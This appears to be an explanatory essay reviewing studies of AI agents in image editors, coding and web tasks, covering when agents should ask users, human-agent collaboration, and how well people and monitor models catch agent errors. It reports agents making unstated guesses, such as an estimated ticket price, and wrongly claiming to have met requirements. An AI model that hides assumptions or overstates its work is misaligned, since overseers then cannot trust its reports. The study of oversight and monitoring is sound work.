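Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of making a photograph too warm, and answering a question takes the user one minute. If the warmth is on an adjustment layer, the user can correct it in 20 seconds. Guessing would then take up 8 seconds of the user's time on average, so the agent should go ahead. If the agent is about to apply the same warmth to sixty photographs and export them for a client, a repair might take 30 minutes. The average would then be 12 minutes, so the agent should ask.

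The same reasoning explains why approval prompts often do little good. A prompt helps only if the user can tell from it that something is wrong. If *s* is the chance that they can, the prompt is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × *r* is greater than *q*. For example, an action might have a 5% chance of needing a ten-minute repair, and its prompt might take 5 seconds to answer. If the prompt only shows an OK button, the user might spot one error in ten, and the prompt saves only 3 seconds on average. If it shows a preview and the user spots eight in ten, it saves 24 seconds.

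The agent doesn't have these numbers. A model's confidence is a poor guide to *p*. One developer said that agents were wrong about their own reasons perhaps 10% of the time and still sounded very confident. The repair time also grows as the agent builds on its guess. The wrong typeface in a logo takes seconds to change at first, but much longer once the agent has converted the letters to shapes and put the logo on forty packaging designs. *q* depends on what the person is doing, since a question is less disruptive to someone who is already watching the canvas than to someone in a meeting.

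An agent can often reduce interruptions and the trouble caused by wrong guesses, even if it can't estimate either exactly. It can ask all its questions at the start, so that it interrupts the user only once, or make an uncertain edit on a separate layer, so that a wrong guess is easy to undo. It can also show two or three versions and let the user choose. This would have helped with the clown make-up, because a beginner can pick the best of three mouths more easily than explain where the mouth should go.

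Mozannar and colleagues told their orchestrator to try the other agents first and to ask the user for help only if it got stuck. They arrived at this rule by using the system informally, and they point out that there is no clear signal for when to ask, which makes the rule hard to improve. A harness could collect such a signal by having the agent write down its best guess at the user's answer before each question. If the answer matched the guess, the question was probably unnecessary. Users' later corrections would show where the agent should have asked but didn't.

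## Do people and agents do better together than alone?

Beginners do better in Photoshop with a model's guidance than without it, and agents finish more tasks when an expert corrects them. There is much less evidence that a skilled person does better with an agent than alone. *ProSoftArena* includes the most detailed test of expert correction, in which the expert may have saved little or no time.

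People and models can divide the work in three main ways. The model can explain each step while the person uses the software, the agent can do the work while the person corrects it, or the agent can do the routine steps and leave judgements of taste to the person.

### Better than whom?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

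Suppose a beginner finishes 30% of a set of edits alone, an agent finishes 60% alone, and together they finish 50%. The agent has helped the beginner, but the two finish fewer edits together than the agent does alone.

The results also differed by kind of task. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone at making decisions. They did slightly better on average when creating content, but that gain was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before agents could operate Photoshop, so they are only indirect evidence about editing.

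Combinations also tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the start, and to lose when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task know when to overrule the AI. Experts are still far ahead of agents on hard Photoshop work, so for now they should gain from working with agents.

### The model guides and the person acts

*PSBench* includes a test in which novices did the Photoshop work themselves while a model guided them step by step. According to its abstract, the guidance significantly raised their completion rates and reduced the time they spent on operations. The abstract doesn't give figures for either gain.

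The result makes sense because people and agents have different weaknesses. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that models often understood the goal of an edit and planned the steps well, but agents struggled to carry out difficult tasks. A beginner can usually drag a brush across a sky but may not know that the job needs a layer mask. Zhang and colleagues conclude that collaboration may be more practical than full autonomy in complex professional software.

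*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants. Twenty people used both in Google Sheets and in Figma, an interface design program that was new to all of them. One assistant tried to do the whole task from a written request. The other gave instructions with pictures of the relevant buttons, and could automate small or repetitive steps if the user chose.

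| Measure | Sheets, automatic | Sheets, guided | Figma, automatic | Figma, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished everything | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Average share of the task completed | 35.0% | 88.5% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Average accuracy on the completed part | 12.0% | 82.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |

Participants made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the automatic assistant and 89 with the guided one. About three quarters of the attempts with the automatic assistant involved undoing its mistakes. With the guided assistant, more than half were refinements, such as resizing a shape or changing a colour.

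This is strong evidence for guidance over a poor automatic assistant, but weak evidence against current agents. Khurana and colleagues gave the automatic assistant a limited set of ready-made functions, and it could fail when a request combined several actions. They wanted it to make mistakes, as commercial assistants did at the time. The study also didn't test people working without an assistant, so it doesn't show how much either assistant helped.

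### The agent acts and an expert corrects it

*ProSoftArena* tested two ways for an expert to help an agent. In the first, the expert watched in real time and took over when the agent made a serious error, went badly off course or was about to do something irreversible. They fixed the problem and handed control back. In the second, the agent could ask for help, stating why and exactly what it needed done, and the expert did it.

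The January version of the paper reports results for GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL. All the tests took place in VS Code, so none involved judging pictures. Hands-on time is the average per task.

| Agent and kind of task | Alone | With takeover | Hands-on time | Able to ask | Hands-on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single operations | 55.6% | 100% | 16.0 s | 55.6% | 0 s |
| GPT-5, complete tasks | 26.7% | 73.3% | 47.5 s | 33.3% | 2.7 s |
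| Qwen2.5-VL, single operations | 38.9% | 100% | 20.8 s | 38.9% | 0 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, complete tasks | 6.7% | 66.7% | 62.4 s | 13.3% | 2.6 s |

Letting the expert take over greatly raised success, especially for the weaker model. On complete tasks, the expert stepped in 2.9 times on average with GPT-5 and 3.9 times with Qwen. Letting the agents ask for help made little difference because they rarely did. The percentages are consistent with 18 single operations and 15 complete tasks. If those were the counts, being able to ask helped each model complete only one more task.

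The paper concludes that modest human oversight can greatly improve reliability, but the effort looks less modest when compared with the time an expert needs to do the work alone. Across all 13 applications in the benchmark, experts averaged 14.8 seconds for a single operation and 83.1 seconds for a complete task. So an expert helping GPT-5 with a single operation spent slightly longer operating the software than experts usually needed for the whole job.

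On full tasks, the expert helping GPT-5 spent less time at the controls than the expert average, but more than a quarter of the tasks still failed. An expert had completed each task when the researchers checked the scoring scripts, so the success rate to compare against is close to 100%. By the measure in the meta-analysis, the pair did worse than the better partner, the expert, alone. Perhaps the agent went wrong again after the expert handed back control.

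A rough calculation estimates how much time an expert could save on the 15 complete tasks. It assumes that the average of 83.1 seconds applies to each task in VS Code, and that the expert does any unfinished work by hand.

| Approach | Expert's time at the controls | Time left out |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything by hand | 21 minutes | None |
| Let GPT-5 try, then do its 11 failures by hand | 15 minutes | Writing requests and checking results |
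| Take over during the work, then do the 4 failures by hand | 17 minutes | Writing requests, watching and checking |

In the second approach, GPT-5 saves the expert about 22 seconds per task. If writing the request and checking the result take longer than that, the expert would be faster working alone. The tasks that agents fail are probably harder than average, which would reduce the saving further.

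Watching an agent do a task can take an expert longer than doing it by hand. GPT-5 averaged 19.8 steps on complete tasks with takeover. At 15 seconds per step, about the interval between GPT-6 Astra's looks at the screen in the September speed test, the expert would spend about five minutes watching a task that usually takes less than a minute and a half by hand.

More capable agents change this sum. If *p* is the agent's chance of finishing alone and *T* is the time the person needs to do the job by hand, trying the agent first saves time when

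*p* × *T* > time to write the request and check the result

An agent that succeeded 90% of the time on these tasks would save 75 seconds before that overhead. Even an agent that succeeded 20% of the time would save six minutes on a 30-minute job. The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and does no damage. But a half-finished scene might be useful, and an edit to the wrong layer might take longer to undo than the job would have taken.

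### The agent takes the routine steps

The third way of dividing the work fits what models do well. In *GoldiBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 carried out nearly every edit when given the exact settings, but seldom chose good settings itself. A retoucher could decide how warm a portrait should be and let the agent make the change.

For a single photograph, though, this saves very little time, because the edit is finished once the retoucher has found the right warmth. Delegation becomes worthwhile when one decision applies to many files. Suppose a photographer spends two minutes on the first picture of a set and would need 30 seconds for each of 40 similar ones, or 20 minutes in total for those 40. If an agent applies the settings and the photographer checks each result for 10 seconds, the 40 pictures take about seven minutes, plus any repairs.

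Adobe promotes its assistant partly for jobs like these. The company's June announcement, *Photoshop Desktop AI Assistant (Early Beta)* (Hook, 2026), lists swapping a background, resizing a design for every platform and cleaning up layers. Creative Bloq's *Adobe's AI assistant means Photoshop is no longer a passive tool* adds renaming layers and applying presets in bulk.

Some of these jobs are more routine than others. Renaming a layer can't spoil a picture, but turning a wide poster into a tall one means deciding what to crop and how large to make the title, so a person should check every version.

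Even a mechanical step can go wrong. In Digital Camera World's *I tried Photoshop's new AI Assistant*, a reviewer asked the assistant to remove stray hairs, and it removed the whole person. When asked to make the eyes stand out, it brightened and saturated the face, which brought out the redness in the skin. The reviewer had to correct the mistakes by hand and thought doing the edits alone would probably have been faster, but did not time the comparison.

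### Why beginners gain more than experts

Guidance mainly saves the time a person spends working out what to do. Suppose reading an instruction takes 20 seconds. A beginner who would have searched the menus for three minutes saves two minutes and 40 seconds. An expert who would have found the tool in two seconds loses 18 seconds. Guidance can also help a beginner finish an edit that they would otherwise have abandoned, while an expert would have finished it anyway.

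Some participants in the Figma and Sheets study complained that the guidance was too detailed for tasks they already knew. Khurana and colleagues then tried a version for Photoshop with ten people, four of them experienced users. It skipped steps the user had already done, and all four experienced users liked this. A researcher secretly chose which step to show next, so the test doesn't show that software can do this reliably.

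*CaseMaster* (2026) found a similar split in medical training, where people practised presenting patients' cases with help from a language model. Novices benefited more from help with drafting, while some experienced participants found the structured approach didn't suit how they worked. Everyone valued quick feedback on their own attempts. An experienced retoucher might also prefer criticism to instructions, but current models would often criticise poorly because they accept many edits that are too strong or too weak.

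Experts can also benefit by delegating work they could do themselves but don't want to. Their skill makes this safer, because they are more likely to notice a bad mask and know how to repair it. A beginner saves more time if the agent succeeds, but may have no way to recover if it fails.

### Which steps would people hand over?

The usual argument for delegation is that creative work includes a lot of labour that nobody would miss. In Digital Camera World's *ChatGPT Photoshopped this photo for me*, a professional photographer had still not edited a set of pictures from June and wanted a faster way to work, despite being wary of AI. Six of the 20 participants in the Figma and Sheets study preferred the automatic assistant, most of them computer science professionals. One of them had no interest in learning to draw shapes in Figma and said "I just want to get the work done". An older participant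 didn't have the patience to experiment.

Khurana and colleagues argue against making full automation the default. In their study, 18 participants felt more in control with guidance in Sheets, and 16 did in Figma. Many described full automation as a gamble because they couldn't tell what they would get. The automatic assistant's errors probably added to that feeling, so some of them might be more willing to give control to an agent that usually succeeded.

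Some objections to agents would remain even if they were reliable. *GUIDE*, a benchmark built from recordings of 120 novice sessions in programs such as PowerPoint and Photoshop, is based on the view that people value exploring, iterating and refining their ideas. An illustrator may not know which colour they want until they have tried several, and they lose the chance to discover a different picture if an agent goes straight to a good one.

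This also affects authorship. An illustrator who asks an agent to rename layers still makes all the decisions about the picture. Creative Bloq notes that Adobe's assistants can also review a design or suggest changes, such as new text to match a new style, and expects this to be more controversial. An assistant used this way helps decide what the work should be. The illustrator can refuse its suggestions, but one who accepts most of them has handed over some creative decisions as well as routine steps.

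Loss of skill is a concern mainly for people who are still learning. In the Figma and Sheets study, 16 participants said guidance helped them learn the steps, and half went on to use features they had learned when doing later tasks. Eleven felt dependent on the automatic assistant and doubted that they could do similar tasks without it. The study was short, so it can't show whether a professional who delegates masking for a year gets worse at it.

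Photoshop's assistant lets people choose each time whether it makes an edit automatically or shows them the steps. PetaPixel's *Photographers Can Now Tell Photoshop How to Edit Their Images* (2026) suggests that showing the steps could have large educational benefits if Adobe does it well. A student could learn to make a mask by hand and let the assistant export the files. But a student with a deadline may choose the automatic edit every time.

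These views come from a few reviewers, researchers and study participants, so they don't show how common each one is among professional artists, editors or game developers.

### Counting all of the person's time

A fair comparison has to include all the time the person spends on the task: writing the request, watching, answering questions, taking over, checking the result and repairing it. The agent's running time counts only while it keeps the person from doing something else.

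Suppose a background swap takes a retoucher six minutes by hand. With an agent, the retoucher spends one minute writing the request, a minute and a half checking the result and an average of one minute on repairs. If the retoucher does other work during the agent's four-minute run, the agent saves two and a half minutes. Watching the run instead brings the retoucher's time to seven and a half minutes, longer than doing the job by hand.

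The comparison must also measure quality, because an agent can save time by producing a worse picture. Reviewers should score edits without knowing who made them, and open the files to see whether the layers are usable. Third, the comparison must measure skill. A study should test both beginners and experts, and later test them without the assistant to see what they have learned or forgotten.

None of the results above cover all three:

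| Study | Person's time | Quality of the result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PSBench* | Time on operations | Completion | Novices |
| *ProSoftArena* | Time at the controls, without watching | Completion | Experts |
| Khurana and colleagues | Participants' impressions | Completion and accuracy | People new to Figma, with some signs of learning |

Practice with the assistant can also distort a comparison. In *Analyzing Multimodal Interaction Strategies for LLM-Assisted Manipulation of 3D Scenes* (2024), people edited 3D scenes with a language model's help. In their first task, they spent more than five times as long on small, exploratory changes as on bulk changes, but completed 66% more of the required editing steps in bulk. They did much better in the second task, but according to the paper, this improvement can't be attributed to the model because nobody did the tasks without it.

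A better study would give beginners and experienced retouchers time to practise, then have each group do comparable edits without help, with guidance, and with an agent they could correct. It would also run the agent alone on the same edits, because the meta-analysis found that people working with AI outperform unaided people more easily than they outperform whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone.

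## Can people tell when the agent has gone wrong?

People often miss an agent's mistakes when nothing on the screen looks broken. In two studies that used web or coding tasks, people caught between 39% and 65% of such mistakes, and many felt sure about work that was wrong. Similar figures for image editors or game engines are hard to find, if they exist.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used or reviewed Magentic-UI, the web agent that lets a user edit its plan and take over its browser.

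In the first study, each person ran three jobs at the same time and could step in or try again. The results show how many errors got past a person who was there to correct them, but not how often the agent fails in general, because the researchers chose jobs on which it sometimes went wrong.

| Job | Finished attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List a website's appetisers that contain tuna | 10 | 5 |
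| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

The errors were small. One person added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, read in the log that the cart held three items, and believed it, although the browser showed only two. In six of the attempts at the aquarium job, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

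Some people had doubts but didn't act on them. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Several looked further only if the final answer seemed unlikely, so they could miss an estimated ticket price, which usually seems plausible.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished job. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People had to decide whether each answer was correct, and they could still open the full trace. For some jobs, the researchers also accepted the reply that there was too little information to tell.

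| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The catch rates match 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the best and worst summaries differ by only six catches. Each summary came with its own set of jobs, and some sets may have been easier. People spent longest with the specification, and the extra time alone may explain why they caught more.

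People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, or that they would have done the job in a similar way. But a good method can still give a wrong answer. For example, a sensible way to compare aquarium prices is to look up the ticket prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. If the agent guessed one of the prices, every step in the flowchart would still look right.

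Knowing the process helped when the agent had left out a step. One person caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. People also felt lost when a summary gave them the result without enough of the process. But a list of sensible steps is poor evidence that the agent carried out each one correctly. Some people accepted wrong answers because they came with supporting screenshots, without opening all of the screenshots.

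### Checks that couldn't have found the fault

Careless acceptance explains only some of the misses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people checking a coding agent's work. Each person had six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a defect the researchers had planted. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

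People readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Most of them had tried to check:

| What people did about a hidden defect | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the remaining two defects by other routes, one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

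One task shows why effort wasn't enough. The agent had to add up members' bills, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and asking the agent to check its own code might not have either. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed the defect in another task, where the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

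In about half the cases, by the paper's own count, participants produced the evidence needed to expose the defect, so the paper's conclusion that they never did is too strong. Still, most failures came from missing evidence. In 34 of the 43 cases that people got wrong, they never saw anything that gave the defect away. In five others they saw the evidence but didn't understand what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but couldn't fix it.

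People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. After they saw their results, the match between their confidence and their success did not reliably improve in the second round.

Time was a better sign of whether people had found the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they found it. Asking people how thoroughly they checked may be more useful than asking how sure they are when deciding whether they should look again.

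More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no clear difference. If the same is true of editing, beginners, who gain most from an agent's help, would be the least able to check its work. Someone who knows Photoshop well but has never used an agent would supervise one better than someone who uses agents daily but doesn't know what a layer mask is.

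A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. People improved from 28% to 51% between rounds. They ran extra checks about equally often in both rounds, so the improvement came from choosing more revealing tests.

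### Watching only what the agent touches

A different weakness of watching an agent live is that people look where the agent is working. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this using websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they may not want, such as a pre-ticked consent box for sharing their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed.

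People avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14, which seems to include the four ties. The share of people who avoided the trick of settings ticked in advance rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when supervising.

This is weaker evidence for human supervision than it looks, because Operator was good at avoiding these tricks by itself. In an earlier test with nobody watching, it avoided 11 of them and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, supervisors' success ranged from 25% to 82%. Supervisors also avoided some tricks by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which is safe on a shopping site but leaves the job undone.

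Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. One person said they hadn't seen the products that the agent didn't click. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

Similarly, if an agent in an image editor is brightening a person's eyes, the supervisor will probably watch the eyes and may miss a change in the background. An agent's suggestions can also influence what people want. In interviews for *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), people who edited images with controls chosen by an AI said that the suggestions inspired them but also steered them. One objected that after even a brief look at the AI's idea, "you're already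 being primed very quickly". A supervisor may then partly forget their own idea and approve a picture because it matches the agent's.

### What would people miss in a picture or a game?

All the error counts above come from web and coding tasks, so the answer for creative work has to be inferred. Creative work has a clear advantage because much of the result is visible. A person can see that a face has turned orange without reading a trace, whereas a wrong ticket price in a web task looks just like a right one.

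But a project contains much more than the picture on the screen:

| Defect | What the person sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Orange skin | An orange face | A glance |
| An edit at half the right strength | A plausible picture | A comparison with the original or a reference |
| Layers merged into one | The same picture as before | Opening the layers panel |
| Original photograph overwritten | The edited picture, as expected | Opening the original file |
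| Sound two frames late | A normal timeline | Playing that moment closely |
| Missing collision shape in a distant room | A game that starts and runs | Walking into the object in that room |

Most of these errors resemble the planted coding defects in that an ordinary check doesn't reveal them. Playing the first minute of a game, like rerunning the supplied example, shows only that the part tested works. A developer will find the missing collision shape only by going to the affected room and bumping into things.

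People also tend to discover hidden defects late. A designer may find the merged layers two weeks after approving a poster, when the client asks to move the title. By then the agent's undo history is probably gone, and the designer has to rebuild the background behind the text.

People won't catch every visible fault either. In *GoldiBench*, people accepted some edits of the wrong strength even when they could compare them with the target picture. Someone who has only a written request would presumably accept more.

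Errors are also harder to define. Three people in the aquarium job noticed that ticket prices varied from day to day and wanted to handle this in different ways. Others changed their goals after seeing the agent's results, or decided that five recipes out of six were good enough. A client who asks for a "moody" portrait may not know how dark it should be until they see one, so they are deciding what they want as well as checking the work.

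### Does a list of requirements help?

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expanded the specification into a fuller display. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged eight answers, half of them wrong, by GPT-5 working in Magentic-UI. They judged four with this display and four with the ordinary trace.

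The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the usual spread among the results:

*g* = *J* × (average with new display − average with old display) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread in both groups. *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the way small samples tend to exaggerate the gap. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, and the pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the gap of −41 seconds by 62 gives about −0.67, which the correction brings to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, regardless of sign.

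| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for the difference in time includes zero, so the gain in speed could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance.

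The accuracy figures are more discouraging than they first appear, because the new display didn't help people catch more errors. People made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display, but the paper's breakdown implies that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting answers that were right.

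The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the labels by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Many participants also checked the arithmetic, where it is easy to tell right from wrong, and missed errors elsewhere. But the test may understate the display's value, because participants could use a browser and many redid the task themselves.

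For creative work, lists of assumptions look more promising than ticks. "Merged the retouching into the background layer" would tell a retoucher something they couldn't see in the picture, whereas "Skin looks natural ✓" only repeats the agent's opinion of its own work. In the second study, people praised the lists, and a couple found errors through them. But an agent that hasn't noticed it merged a layer won't list it.

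People can also check a list of their wishes before the work starts, when corrections are easy. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a tool that shows users such a list and lets them edit it before it makes an image. Participants commented favourably on the list, and one said it showed them that the AI had understood the request. Their comments are a good reason to offer such a list, but they aren't evidence that people find more errors in the finished image.

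### Can a second model point out what the agent left unsaid?

Another model could read the agent's work and report choices that the agent never mentioned. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced AgentMonBench in October to test this in programming. They call the second model a monitor, and gave it three kinds of problem, with 100 cases of each:

- They deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer settled.
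- They changed five behaviours in a working program without causing any existing test to fail, and the monitor had to find the changes.
- They took real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor had to identify that choice from the record before the objection.

Eight models did only moderately well as monitors. Two judge models scored how well they named the choice that the user later questioned, and the highest score on the real sessions was 0.52 out of 1. Monitors usually did better when software first grouped the record into requests, actions and results and linked each item to its source.

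A monitor also has to stay quiet when there is nothing to report. Sun and colleagues tested three models on 50 real sessions that contained a choice worth raising and 50 that didn't. These are the results with the grouped record:

| Monitor | Alerts when there was a choice to raise | Alerts when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

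Luna's high detection rate means little, because it raised an alert almost every time. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed nearly half the important choices. If one job in ten contained such a choice, GLM-5.3 would produce about 20 alerts in 100 jobs, only five of them justified, and many users would soon stop reading them.

Longer logs probably wouldn't solve this. Sun and colleagues examined these three models' failures on the real sessions and found that the monitors had been given the relevant events every time. The monitors had trouble identifying which choice mattered, rather like the programmers who produced evidence of a defect but misread it.

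The researchers also added such reviews to Codex and tried it on five known kinds of research mistake. In one, a candidate model appeared to improve after training on 80 extra samples, eight of which were altered copies of data reserved for testing. Codex without the reviews adopted that model and reported the gain. With them, it found the copies, told the user and kept the original model. These are useful demonstrations, but the researchers ran Codex only once with the reviews and once without on each problem, and they had chosen the problems because they knew what could go wrong.

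None of these tests involved users, so it isn't known whether people would act on the alerts. In an image editor, a monitor could warn about merged layers if it had a log of the commands or access to the project file. It would be less reliable at judging whether a sky is too dark, because judge models often miss edits that are too strong or too weak.

### Before-and-after views, measurements and automatic checks

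The evidence for the main remedies is uneven:

| Remedy | Who tested it, and on what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions | 12 people, web questions | No more errors caught, and more confidence in missed ones |
| A second model | Eight models, programming, no users | Missed many choices or raised many false alarms |
| Before-and-after view | No test of error-catching found | Unknown |
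| Measured differences | Models in *GoldiBench*, but no people | Helped the models match a target |
| Automatic checks | 36 people, programming | People spotted visible failures but missed most defects that passed |

The obvious way to catch visual errors is to switch between the before and after versions at the same size and position. Any change in colour or shape should then stand out, even in areas the agent wasn't supposed to edit. This might counter the supervisor's tendency to look only where the agent looks. It wouldn't reveal that layers had been merged, however, and a developer can't compare two versions of a game by looking at its opening screen.

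A related idea is to show people where edits happened. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), 20 people edited images and then viewed a record of their process overlaid on the picture. The study examined how people judge their own and the AI's creative contributions, not whether they could find mistakes. A similar record could still help a supervisor notice a suspicious edit, such as a change to the background when the request concerned only the eyes.

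Measurements could catch changes too slight to see. If an agent is asked to brighten only the eyes, software can count the changed pixels everywhere else, and the count should be close to zero. This doesn't work for an edit such as warming the whole photograph, which is meant to change every pixel. Measurements also need to be put into words, because a beginner won't know what to do with a colour difference of 6 but might understand that the skin has become noticeably redder.

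Automatic checks suit defects that people can't see. A program can count the layers before and after the agent's work, confirm that the original file hasn't changed, or send a game character into every room. The results of *OpenComputer* suggest that programs are good at checking such facts about a file or a running game.

People may trust a passing check too much. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed that the code was correct. The researchers suggest that systems should explain what a passing check establishes and which requirements it didn't cover, but they haven't tested this. For a game, the system could report that the first room loads and the door opens, but that the other eleven rooms haven't been tested.
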